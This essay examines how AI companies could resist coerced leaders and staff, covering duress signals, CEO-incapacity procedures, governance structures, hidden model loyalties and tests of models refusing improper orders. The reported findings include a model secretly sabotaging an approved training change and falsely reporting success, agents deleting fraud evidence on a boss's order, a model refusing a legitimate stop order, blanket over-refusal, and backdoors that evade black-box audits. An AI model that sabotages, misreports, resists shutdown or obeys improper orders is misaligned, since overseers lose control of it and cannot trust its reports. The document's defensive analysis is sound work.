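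An employee's login code would attract fewer pranks than a button on the street, but employees would still mistype it. Suppose 200 employees each log in ten times a day on 250 days a year, and one login in 100,000 triggers the alarm by mistake. That makes five false alarms a year. If a real emergency happens once in 20 years, the security team will see 100 false alarms for every genuine one and may stop believing them. The company can tolerate this if its first response is discreet and takes little effort, such as holding the request while someone checks on the employee. Sending armed police to the employee's house every time would soon make the system unpopular.

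A signal can also endanger the person who uses it. Banks told the Federal Trade Commission that a frightened customer fumbling with a special PIN might seem to be stalling and that the robber might then hurt the customer. Wells Fargo thought complying was safest. Even the manufacturer of the alarm buttons advised customers not to press one until the robber had left. The Commission considered its evidence too anecdotal to show whether special PINs or alarm buttons would reduce crime.

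Distress signals are more promising at an AI company than at a cash machine because help has much longer to arrive. Copying a frontier model may take days, whereas a robber at a cash machine could easily be gone within five minutes, and American police reached only about a quarter of reported robberies that quickly in 2006. But the employee who sends the signal still takes the risk, so the company should let employees decide whether to use it and never blame someone who chose not to.

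A missed check-in is safer in one way, because the victim doesn't have to do anything suspicious in front of the coercer. CertiK recommends that families agree on check-ins. These help only if the coercer doesn't know about them or can't force the victim to keep to them, and people will often forget to check in when nothing is wrong.

### A password its owner can't reveal

Panic codes protect a secret that the victim knows. In *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* (2014, first published in 2012), Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues tried to give people a secret they could use but not describe. They wanted people to learn a password the way they learn to ride a bicycle, since riders usually can't explain how they balance.

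Participants played a computer game in which circles fell down six columns, and they had to press the matching key as each circle reached the bottom. Most circles followed a hidden, repeating sequence of 30 keystrokes. The game adjusted its speed so that players hit about 70 per cent of the circles. Training took 30 to 45 minutes and involved 3,780 circles. To log in later, a person would play for five or six minutes while the game mixed the trained sequence with two unfamiliar ones. The system would accept anyone who played the trained sequence reliably better than the unfamiliar ones.

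In the first experiment, 35 people hit 79.2 per cent of the circles in the trained sequence and 70.6 per cent in the unfamiliar ones. Each row of the table covers a separate group and shows how many of its members had a difference large enough for the researchers to detect.

| Time since training | People tested | People whose learning was detectable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 25 (71%) |
| One week | 32 | 15 (47%) |
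| Two weeks | 80 | 49 (61%) |

The two-week group probably did better than the one-week group because its test was twice as long.

People seemed unable to give the password away. Asked to rate the familiarity of different sequences from 0 to 10, the first group gave the trained one an average of 6.5 and the others 5.15. That suggests vague recognition, which falls far short of being able to recite 30 keystrokes. The researchers also checked whether an attacker could reconstruct the sequence by testing a trained person on every possible run of three keys. The 34 people tested hit 73.9 per cent of the runs from their own sequence and 73.2 per cent of the rest, and the difference was not reliable.

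As a lock, the system would have rejected more than a quarter of its rightful users straight after training and more than half of them a week later. Longer training might fix that, but not the more basic problem that a coercer doesn't need to know the password if he can make its owner use it. Bojinov and colleagues recognised that an attacker could force a trained person to log in remotely and then take over the session, so they designed the system for a guarded entrance where people have to appear in person.

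The game at the entrance would stop a kidnapper from entering in an administrator's place, but it would not stop a tiger kidnapping, because the administrator herself would play it, pass the test and do what the gang had told her to do.

### Who may declare a leader captured

If an AI company suspects that someone is threatening a junior administrator, a manager can suspend the administrator's access and apologise later if the suspicion was wrong. Suspending a chief executive's access is much harder, because the executive may insist that nothing is wrong and dismiss anyone who disagrees.

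Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment to the American constitution deals with a similar problem, a president who can't do the job but may not admit it. The vice-president and a majority of the Cabinet can declare the president unable to serve, and the vice-president immediately becomes acting president. Congress can also choose another body to fill the Cabinet's role. A president who declares that no inability exists regains the powers of the office unless the same officials object within four days.

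If they do object, Congress must assemble within 48 hours and has 21 days to decide, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 1* explains. The vice-president is meant to stay in charge during that time. The president returns to power unless two-thirds of each house find the president unable to serve.

Rivals could abuse such a procedure, as the Soviet Union's vice-president did in August 1991. The vice-president's one well-defined power was to replace the president temporarily if he died, resigned or became incapacitated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Yanayev Viewed as More of a Hard-Line Conservative*. On 19 August, Gennady Yanayev took over from Mikhail Gorbachev, supposedly because of Gorbachev's health. Yanayev told reporters that Gorbachev was "very tired" and that he hoped Gorbachev would return to office. But there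 had been no recent sign of illness, according to a report from that day republished by AP (2021).

The plotters were in fact holding Gorbachev under house arrest in Crimea. The National Security Archive (2011) identifies their leaders as the head of the KGB and the defence minister. They acted the day before Gorbachev was due to sign a treaty that hard-liners opposed. The coup collapsed within days, but it shows a danger of cancelling a captive's authority. If that authority passes to someone working with the captors, they gain from the capture.

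The Twenty-fifth Amendment's drafters worried about such abuse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 5* (2024), they required the agreement of officials close to the president and presumably loyal to him. They also gave Congress a deadline and made it harder to keep a president out against his will than to remove him by impeachment. Even so, they accepted that the procedure would depend on the good faith of the people using it. Nobody used Section 4 in its first half-century, as the Congressional Research Service noted in 2018, so these safeguards were not tested in practice during that time.

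An AI company could use similar protections while giving rivals less to gain. The United States always needs someone with a president's powers, so those powers must pass to someone else. An AI company can usually go a week without anyone removing a model's safeguards, so it can suspend the chief executive's most dangerous powers without giving them to anyone else. The right-hand column of the table shows one possible version.

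| | American president | Chief executive of an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the declaration | The vice-president and most of the Cabinet | Two of three people chosen in advance, none of whom would take over |
| Immediate effect | The vice-president takes over | Nobody can act on the chief executive's orders about weights, safeguards or appointments |
| Who reviews a dispute | Congress, within 21 days | The board, within seven days |
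| Vote needed to continue | Two-thirds of both houses | Two-thirds of the board |
| If there is no such vote | The president returns | The chief executive's powers return after a private meeting in person |

The company should also define duress narrowly. The amendment's supporters insisted that it was not a way to remove an unpopular or failed president, and a board that dislikes a chief executive's strategy has other remedies. The people who declare duress should rely on specific evidence, such as a duress signal, a disappearance or information from the police, and should have to put their reasons in writing.

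Leaders may also be willing to step aside if they are sure they will get their powers back. Another part of the amendment lets presidents hand over power voluntarily. George W. Bush did so in 2002 and 2007, and Joe Biden in 2021, while under anaesthetic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment*. A chief executive who has received a threat could hand over power in the same way, without having to prove that the threat was serious.

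Others can sometimes refuse to act on a leader's words without removing the leader. On 4 November 2017, while in Saudi Arabia, Lebanon's prime minister, Saad Hariri, announced his resignation, saying his life was in danger. Lebanon's president, Michel Aoun, refused to accept it. He said that whatever Hariri said there "does not reflect reality", according to DW's *Lebanon demands Saudi Arabia return Hariri* (2017). He later called Hariri a hostage and asked him to come home and resign in person.

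Hariri tweeted that he was "very, very well", according to CNN's *Lebanese PM held 'captive' in Saudi, president says* (2017), and the Saudi government said he was free. Aoun was not neutral, since he was an ally of Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed group that Hariri had criticised in his announcement. But Aoun's request didn't depend on who was right, because it would delay a genuine resignation by only a few weeks. Hariri returned after almost three weeks and suspended his resignation, telling viewers he was responding to the president's request, DW reported.

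A company could likewise ask a leader to repeat any drastic order in person and in private. This is less insulting than a declaration of incapacity, and it gives the leader a chance to ask for help. It may not work if someone is still holding the leader's family.

### An order at 2 a.m.

Suppose two men are holding the chief executive of an AI company at her home. At 2 a.m. she messages the engineer on night duty, asking for the safeguards to be removed from the newest model for one customer. She wants it done immediately, and the engineer must tell nobody. The company's published rule is that such changes need other people's approval and a 12-hour wait.

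The engineer sends the message to the security desk, which calls the chief executive on a number it already has. This call would probably expose someone who had stolen her account or imitated her voice, because the real chief executive would know nothing about the order. In this case she is being held at gunpoint, and she confirms the order. The desk then asks her the same harmless question it asks everyone on such calls, and she gives the answer that means she is in danger. If she had been too frightened to give that answer, or if the men had forced her to reveal both answers and guessed correctly which was safe, the desk would not have learned from the call that she was in danger.

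The security desk tells her that the change will take effect at 2 p.m., as it would tell anyone. It also alerts three people she can't dismiss, each of whom can cancel the order. Even without the danger signal, the waiting period might have been enough to stop the change, because somebody could have noticed when she missed a 9 a.m. meeting. The wait would have been less useful if the men had held her children and sent her to the meeting. It would also have delayed a genuine order by 12 hours, but removing a model's safeguards is rarely urgent.

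At 2.20 a.m. two of the three people suspend her sensitive powers, cancel the order and call the police. They leave the notice about 2 p.m. on her screen so that the men don't realise what has happened. The company now treats her as the prison service would treat a captive warden, so when she rings at 4 a.m. to say that it was all a misunderstanding, nobody lifts the suspension.

The police have until 2 p.m., when the men expect results. If the police need longer, the company can extend the wait, which will look less suspicious if its published rule allows extensions without an explanation. Suspension can't stop the men from forcing her to tell them what she knows, or from hurting her if they discover the deception, so the company should let the police decide what to tell the men. Suspension also relies on the judgment and honesty of the two people who ordered it.

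The police free her at noon. Once they have confirmed that her family is safe, she meets two reviewers in private. They check every order she has given since colleagues last knew she was free, then restore her powers. She also gets new passwords and a new danger signal at the meeting, because Clark and Hengartner warn that if people can reset such codes remotely, a coercer can force them to do it.

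If the alarm had been false, the same meeting could have restored her powers that morning. If rivals had invented the danger and refused to arrange a meeting, the suspension would have ended within seven days unless two-thirds of the board voted to continue it. The greatest weakness of this last step is that the threat may continue after the rescue. If the men's associates can still reach her family, she may tell the reviewers that she is fine and return to work under someone else's control.

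### When capture lasts for months

A chief executive who has been serving an outside party for months would probably give the same order at 2 p.m. on a weekday, with a plausible business reason. He would take the call-back calmly, give the safe answer and wait out the 12 hours.

If the call-back exposed half of all overnight kidnappings and the waiting period exposed 60 per cent of the rest, one in five would go undetected. If each step exposed only 5 per cent of long-term captures, about 90 per cent would go undetected. Clark and Hengartner's examples of a patient coercer include an employer and an intrusive partner, who may be present for years.

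A captured executive may not want to send a distress signal. He may have taken money, or he may fear exposure more than he dislikes obeying. Regular private meetings with an outside lawyer would at least give him repeated chances to change his mind without doing anything unusual.

Permissions that expire give other people more chances to notice that something is wrong. Suppose reviewers have a 5 per cent chance of spotting a problem each time they examine an order to remove safeguards. They would examine a permanent order only once, but if the chief executive had to renew it every month, they would have a 46 per cent chance of spotting the problem within a year. The real figure would be lower if reviewers began to approve renewals out of habit, so different people should examine them.

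Compulsory leave may help too. Many banks make employees in sensitive jobs take two weeks off in a row, because some frauds are exposed when someone else does the work. An AI company could do the same with its executives and have their temporary replacements review any unusual exceptions or arrangements. An executive hiding something would have to explain it or hope that the replacement didn't notice.

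These checks target orders that somebody can recognise as dangerous. They would probably miss a captured chief executive who never touched the weights or the safeguards but kept hiring people his controller recommended.

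## AI systems that refuse improper orders, and AI systems with hidden loyalties

As AI models take over more of the work at frontier laboratories, resistance to a captured chief executive's orders will increasingly depend on whether the models can refuse them. So it matters what developers train their models to refuse, and whether someone could secretly train a model to side with an outsider.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

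On 21 January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behaviour it wants the model to have. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic itself asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters or an employee might refuse to break competition law (quoted in Abiri, 2026). In other matters, Anthropic's instructions outrank those of the businesses that build on Claude, and the businesses' instructions outrank the user's.

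OpenAI relies more on a fixed ranking. Its *Model Spec* (2025, version of 27 October) puts a set of "root" rules above every instruction, including OpenAI's own messages to the model. In one example, a message with OpenAI's level of authority announces a "safety testing mode" and tells the model to ignore all safety policies. The model should still refuse a forbidden request. This is useful against coercion because a threatened employee could quickly write such a message.

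Most root rules prohibit conduct that could contribute to a catastrophe, injure people, break the law or undermine the ranking itself. OpenAI also promises not to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes". But a model must not report wrongdoing on its own initiative. OpenAI's automated systems look for misuse, and the company may tell the police about an imminent danger after a person reviews the case.

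OpenAI last revised these rules on 18 August 2026. The changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* mostly concern teenagers and how a model should handle false premises or describe its own limits, so the ranking is probably unchanged.

Anthropic's rule requires more judgment from the model, because the model has to recognise when a concentration of power is illegitimate. Both documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave that way. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests OpenAI released in March 2026 to measure the gap.

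### How models respond to improper orders

There is no known test in which a model receives an improper order that appears to come from its own developer's chief executive. The closest published tests involve ordinary users or the bosses of fictional companies.

Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026) tested five leading models on 138 authoritarian requests at six levels of difficulty, including requests for help with mass surveillance and with hiding a model's safety problems from inspectors. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent.

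At the hardest level, Hall asked for routine changes to software with an obviously repressive purpose, and all five models complied almost every time. Opus 4.6, for example, added record-keeping to a program that identified a company's critics and gave them worse answers. Hall notes that his test can't show what someone with special access could do. But the coding result is a bad sign for laboratories, where much of the work is code and a captured executive would have no reason to say what the code was for.

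*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on 576 requests that would shift power. The models refused 3.1 per cent of the requests in which the user would gain power at nobody's expense, and 23.6 per cent of those in which the user would take it from someone else. For the second kind, the refusal rate rose from 13.8 per cent when an individual would lose power to 41.3 per cent when a whole society would. A low refusal rate isn't necessarily a failure, since people may legitimately compete for a rival's job or licence.

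The models were no less likely to refuse users who already held a dominant position, and if anything refused them slightly more often. The odds of refusal also roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent, which could matter in a laboratory where agents pass on a leader's orders. But Martorell and colleagues had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and a user who claims high rank in a message has much less power over a model than someone who can retrain it.

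Orders from an employer can strongly affect what an AI system does. *Do LLMs Have a Conscience?* placed GPT-4o in 102 fictional corporate roles, where it had to choose between helping a user and benefiting the company at the user's expense. It chose the ethical option in 53.9 per cent of cases, but never after a notice from the chief executive told it to recommend the harmful one. GPT-4o is an old model that OpenAI has withdrawn from ChatGPT, so this result is mainly useful as a warning of what to test for in newer models.

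Newer agents don't reliably refuse improper orders from a boss either. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a fictional chief executive told AI agents to delete messages containing evidence of fraud and of violence against an employee. Some agents refused, but others deleted the messages, including one that reasoned it had to comply with a "direct administrative order".

The same model can also respond to the same boss in very different ways. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 work for a fictional founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000. In one run, the model sent 11 investors a figure that the company's lawyer hadn't approved, then removed the payment from a list of assets when the founder called it outdated, but refused to rewrite the board minutes. In another run, it refused to send the figure. In a third,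 it sent the figure, then warned the investors not to rely on it, although the founder had told the model to stop acting.

*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) tests a model in ten scenarios in which a company's leaders overrule a written assessment by their own expert and order a harmful act. In one, the leaders of an AI company overrule the general counsel to sell users' private conversations. The test also records how the model treats two uneasy employees, including whether it tells them to fall in line, which a captured leader would also want it to do. A laboratory could adapt this design to test for the danger fairly directly by replacing the harmful act with an order to remove safeguards.

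### When a model overrides a legitimate order

A model that would stop a captured leader might also stop one who is acting freely. Lynch and colleagues simulated a research project at Google DeepMind in which the project lead had approved a change to a model's training. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as the project's research agent, had objected that the change might harm the model's welfare. Gemini interfered with the change in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of those it hid what it had done. In one run, it made the change ineffective and then reported that the training had completed successfully.

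The other 11 models interfered secretly in only one of 220 runs, though several often blocked or altered the work and told the team. Lynch and colleagues looked for situations that would provoke such behaviour, so these figures don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not secretly sabotage its work or deceive the people it answers to. This is a sensible limit on conscientious objection because a leader can appeal against an open refusal but may never discover secret sabotage.

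### Why a refusal may not hold

A model can't determine from a message alone who sent it or whether the sender is being coerced. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as the requests didn't look harmful.

Giving leaders a secret code doesn't guarantee that an AI system will stop when they tell it to. In *SysAdmin* (2026), researchers sent models a security alert that included the correct code and told them to abandon their task. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs, calling the request unverified and demanding signed credentials. Some suspicion is reasonable when someone may have coerced the code's owner, but here it made the model harder to stop.

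A model should treat orders to stop differently from orders to remove a safeguard, as a company should when humans approve them. It should accept an order to stop from any authorised person, but remove a safeguard only after checking that the approval software has recorded enough consents. This check is much easier than judging whether a chief executive sounds frightened.

Anyone who steals a model's weights, or an insider who controls its training, can retrain it to stop refusing improper orders, even if the published rules stay the same. OpenAI requires a broad group of staff to approve changes to its Model Spec. Zvi argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is too early for Anthropic to make its constitution hard to amend, because the company still has a lot to learn. He may well be right about the text, but retraining that weakens a model's refusals should still need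 several approvals, because those refusals are a safeguard.

A coercer could also demand a version of the model that was never trained to refuse. Delaney and colleagues point out that helpful-only versions of Mythos Preview existed alongside the standard one during training. OpenAI considers what it calls "rail free" models very useful for safety testing. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its "mainline, general-access Claude models", and it told TIME that the models it supplies to the American military might not be trained on the same constitution. A commenter quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* called a public rulebook "cold comfort" if the more powerful model inside the company follows a different one.

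### How one coerced act could last for years

Suppose a gang takes an engineer's family hostage to make her tamper with a model's training, and the police free the family the next day. The gang no longer controls her, but the model may keep acting in the gang's interest wherever people use it. A captured employee might need further threats or payments to stay loyal, and might go to the police, but the gang faces neither problem with the model.

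The company might then use the model to help build the next one. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Davidson and others, describes how a chief executive could have an AI workforce make its successors secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation could pass the loyalty on until it reached military systems. An executive under someone else's control could give the same instruction.

This chain would need more capable AI than exists today. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish a *backdoor*, which makes a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger, from a sophisticated loyalty, which makes it work towards the attacker's goals in many kinds of situations. They think simple backdoors are already feasible, but that current models lack the awareness and independence for sophisticated loyalties. A coerced engineer is therefore more likely to plant a simple backdoor, which could still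 do great damage if the model writes other people's software.

To prevent hidden loyalties, Davidson and his co-authors want independent experts to examine finished models, their training data and the code that trains them. They also want models that do AI research to refuse to insert a loyalty or help anyone get around security. Their most ambitious proposal is to give several independent parties access to the strongest systems, so that no small group alone can use them or check them with equally capable tools. This would give a coercer more people to approach, though the danger is smaller if those parties can use the model but can't copy or retrain it.

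Banerjee and Aarne also propose unalterable records of who changed the training systems, which data the company used and where it came from. They would monitor models in use, in case every earlier check misses a hidden loyalty. To find weaknesses before an enemy does, they propose that teams from American intelligence agencies attack the companies' defences, while private security firms try to corrupt the companies' models. They describe all these measures as significantly underdeveloped.

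Records are especially valuable after coercion. Once the engineer's family is safe, she can tell the company what she did. A complete record would then let the company find every affected model and retrain from an earlier version. But if she could edit the record, the gang could have forced her to erase the evidence.

### How well detection works

Questioning a finished model is a poor way to find a hidden loyalty. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, made three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 secretly favour a particular politician in certain conversations. They then tried five ways of getting the models to reveal this. The table shows how much an auditor's prior knowledge helped for those three models.

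| What the auditor knew | Highest share of answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| That models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Also the situation that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| The politician's name, but not the situation | 17% |

An automated auditing agent couldn't reliably tell these models from ordinary ones without the politician's name either.

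The 17 per cent is the share of answers that revealed the loyalty (5 of 30), so it understates how easy detection is in an audit with many questions. If answers were independent, an auditor who asked ten such questions would have an 84 per cent chance of at least one revealing reply. But when the harmful training examples were diluted among ordinary ones, the best method revealed the loyalty in only one answer out of 30, which under the same assumption would reduce the chance to 29 per cent.

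It is therefore very valuable for auditors to know whom a model might serve, and a coerced engineer may be the only person who can tell them. Even if she never learned who was behind the threat, she may know which data she changed. A company that promises not to punish people for disclosing coercion also improves its chances of finding a hidden loyalty.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of 100 training conversations for signs of trouble. It picked out harmful examples even when they made up about 3 per cent of the data, though it became less precise as they grew rarer. At that rate, a sample of 100 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one harmful example. If one in 10,000 were harmful, the chance would be 1 per cent, so a company should screen all its data rather than rely on samples.

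A real attacker could be harder to catch, because they might want only slightly biased advice. The loyal models encouraged extreme acts such as political violence, which a monitor can easily recognise in the training data. But these auditors couldn't look inside the models, and earlier experiments that Lamerton and Roger cite recovered some hidden objectives by doing so. Further safety training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, because it can leave the backdoor in place or teach the model to hide it.

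### Obedience or refusal

One argument for obedience concerns who would decide what a model may refuse. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal and opposes having its models pursue that goal on their own authority. If OpenAI trained them to choose which orders to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone who uses them.

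Hall sets out a democratic version of this argument. A government's request to speed up content moderation could be ordinary administration or the start of repression, and the model has too little information to distinguish the two. On this view, private companies shouldn't use their models to overrule elected governments. The American government raised a related worry when it called Anthropic's influence over its models a security risk.

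Models also judge legitimacy badly. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that models from seven families declined 75 per cent of requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, even where a model discussed what was wrong with the rule. A model that treats all rule-breaking alike may serve a captured leader well if he first turns his orders into rules.

Supporters of refusal reply that a perfectly obedient AI system gives its full power to whoever controls its commander. Few people want soldiers to obey every order, and a model may soon be doing the work of thousands of employees. The ideal of a lawful chain of command also supports refusal when a commander is coerced. A prison officer who ignores a captive warden's orders is still following the prison's chain of command, and a model that waits for confirmation before carrying out a hostage's order would be doing much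 the same.

Abiri objects that Anthropic wrote Claude's limits without public authority. In 2023 the company asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a model, and their principles overlapped with its own by only about half. A model trained on the public's principles performed as well on language and reasoning as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less bias. Abiri wants public institutions to decide such principles. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that treating Claude as a good person hides the fact that the real power belongs to the company that builds and configures it.

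These objections are strong against models that leak documents or sabotage work because they disagree with a decision. They are weaker against a model that openly declines, since people can still do the job themselves or find someone with the authority to overrule it. But once the company has no human staff who can do the work, a refusal becomes a veto, and the company needs an agreed way to overturn it.

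### Refusing and alerting named overseers

A developer could list a few actions that a model must not carry out without recorded approval. This would avoid most of the dispute, because the model wouldn't have to decide who deserves power. These actions might include copying weights, removing safeguards or monitoring, editing the list of approvers, and changing training without leaving a record. If the approval is missing, the model refuses and alerts several named people whom no single leader can replace.

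The alert matters because a coercer can try again after a refusal. If a model refused an improper order nine times out of ten and the coercer could try 20 wordings, he would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If each refusal also sent an alert, and each alert had a 50 per cent chance of leading the overseers to stop him, his chance would fall to about 18 per cent.

OpenAI's ban on whistleblowing need not prevent a model from alerting overseers when its developer has told it to, because the model would be following instructions rather than deciding by itself to write to a newspaper. Like a duress signal, the alert should be invisible to the coercer. The overseers should include a lawyer, in case a court gave the order and required secrecy.

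| Situation | Model obeys every order | Model refuses and alerts overseers | Model acts on its own judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coerced executive orders the removal of safeguards | The coercer succeeds | Overseers can check on the executive | The model may stop it, or may not notice |
| A proper order looks suspicious | The work goes ahead | The work waits for approval | The model may sabotage it |
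| A harmful order looks like routine coding | The coercer succeeds | The coercer probably succeeds | The coercer probably succeeds |
| The coercer controls the overseers too | The coercer succeeds | The coercer succeeds | The model might still stop it |

Independent judgment has a clear advantage only in the last situation. Choosing overseers in different countries makes that situation less likely, and seems better than trusting models that interfere with legitimate work. Harmful orders that look like routine coding are a more serious weakness, because models today rarely recognise them. Software that blocks the listed actions whatever the model does would help, since the coercer would then have to defeat both the software and the model.

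This rule is also easier to test than a general duty to resist illegitimate power. A company could give its model thousands of staged orders, some properly approved and some not, and publish how often the model refused approved orders and how often it obeyed unapproved ones.

### What companies must report about internal models

A published test is of limited use if it covers only the public version of a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which have nearly identical texts, both extend to models that developers use internally. According to Delaney and colleagues' summary from April 2026, each law requires a frontier developer to do the following:

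- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight;
- review whether its protections are adequate before it uses a model extensively inside the company;
- report on the risks of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

The developer must follow its own plan, but neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. SB 53 also requires the developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

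It is less clear whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use. The accompanying code of practice is more specific, but it applies only to developers that have signed it. They must protect against insider threats, describe their security measures to the European AI Office, and explain how they use a model to develop or oversee other models. They must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity.

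These rules leave developers a lot of discretion, and a report could satisfy them without showing whether a coerced executive could bypass a model's refusals. Delaney and colleagues recommend giving regulators details about insider threats, including how many people have each level of access, in a confidential annex because a public version could guide an attacker. A developer could use the same annex to list the internal model versions that lack the usual refusals, name the positions that can authorise their use, and report the results of tests using staged improper orders from its own leaders.

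## Dependence on one leader: ownership, boards and succession

If overseers learn that an outsider controls the company's chief executive, they can do little unless someone has the authority to remove him. Who has that authority depends on who owns the company and who chooses its directors. What happens after his removal depends on the company's succession plan, and companies usually write these plans for leaders who die, fall ill or resign.

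*Key-person risk* is the harm an organisation would suffer if one person died, left or could no longer act. Some companies buy *key-person insurance* against it, which is a policy on the life, and sometimes the health, of someone the company depends on. The company pays the premiums and receives the payout. If a company insures its founder for $50 million and she dies, the money can pay for a search for her successor and reassure lenders in the meantime.

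If a blackmailer gains control of the founder, the insurer pays nothing and the succession plan doesn't start, because she is alive and still in her job. She keeps signing contracts, hiring people and approving releases, so her deputies have no reason to step in.

Protecting a company against the loss of its leader can make capture worse. A board that fears losing a founder may give her more shares, more votes and a long contract so that she stays, but these would make her much harder to remove if someone else began to control her.

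SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, describes its founder Elon Musk to investors as the "driving force" behind its growth. It warns that his death, disability or unwillingness to continue could significantly disrupt its management, yet it has no key-person insurance on him, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk*. The lack of insurance probably matters little, since a payout could hardly replace him. Insurers also might not be able to cover the damage a captured leader did with a frontier model. Nolan reports that Anthropic doubts in its share prospectus whether the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

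### Who could remove the leader

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Once enough directors agree, they can dismiss the chief executive in a single board meeting.

Many founders of technology companies weaken this arrangement with *dual-class shares*, which give their own shares more votes than the public's. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 41 per cent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. The Reuters reporters Wang and Binnie point out that the boards of such companies typically still have the formal power to dismiss the chief executive. But a founder with most of the votes can decide who sits on the board.

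Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta, according to the trading platform Webull. Meta's directors could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then elect new directors who would reinstate him.

SpaceX went further when it sold shares to the public in June 2026. Only holders of its Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and Musk holds about 91.6 per cent of them, according to the filing quoted in PolicyRisk's *What Space Exploration Technologies Corp told the SEC could break it*. Overseers of large investment funds complained in a letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), that "as a mathematical matter" he would have to vote against himself to be removed. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, an amended prospectus, puts his share of all votes at about 82 per cent.

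This control could last even if Musk sold most of his stake. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A#1*, he can choose a majority of the board as long as he holds most of the Class B votes. In many dual-class companies, a founder's shares become ordinary shares when he sells them. If that happened here and the other Class B holders kept theirs, Musk could sell about nine-tenths of his Class B shares and still hold a majority of those remaining.

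CII (2026), an association of large investors, argues that shareholders should have votes in proportion to their shares, so that the board answers to all of them. CII is concerned with accountability in general, but capture makes the problem worse. If an outsider controls a majority owner, that owner is still the only person who can end the arrangement.

The head of Google DeepMind, by contrast, reports to the chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet, who could replace him the same day without asking shareholders. Control depends more on individuals higher up, because Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes. An outsider would probably need to control both of them to control the company through their votes.

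OpenAI has no majority owner. Under the structure it adopted in October 2025, a non-profit foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. But when that structure began, nearly all the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so having a second board added little protection.

### How Anthropic divides control

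Anthropic splits control between a trust and its founders. According to the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The company was due to issue the founders a single special share, with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, just before its public offering. The offering closed on 20 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

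The trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report reposted by Ya Libnan. The trustees have no authority over daily management (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). To remove a captured chief executive, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen or replace them with others willing to act.

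The trust chooses four of the board's seven directors, so a single vacancy among them removes its majority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of those four seats was vacant in early October. The three directors the trust had chosen could then only tie with the other three, and the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. A vote on his own dismissal would surely count as a conflict, but a vote on releasing a model might not, even if someone were blackmailing him to release it.

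The founders' share protects against the capture of any one founder, because a majority of the seven decides how to use it. If an outsider had a 5 per cent chance of controlling each founder, as in earlier examples, and these chances were independent, he would have about a 0.02 per cent chance of controlling at least four. The protection weakens as founders leave. With only three left, he would need to control only two, and the chance would be 0.73 per cent, nearly 40 times as high. The share disappears once there have been fewer than three founders left for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg.

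The real risk is probably higher, because one event could affect several founders. They have worked together for years, most of them in the same company's offices, and two are siblings.

A founder can lose his place in the group by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or giving the others "cause" to remove him. Serving a blackmailer might count as cause, but the founders should say so explicitly. They should also let the others suspend a founder's vote while they investigate whether he is serving one.

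Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. This power would be useful if an outsider captured the trustees, who choose their own successors. But it could also let an outsider who captured most of the founders bypass the trust, if they also won over the employees.

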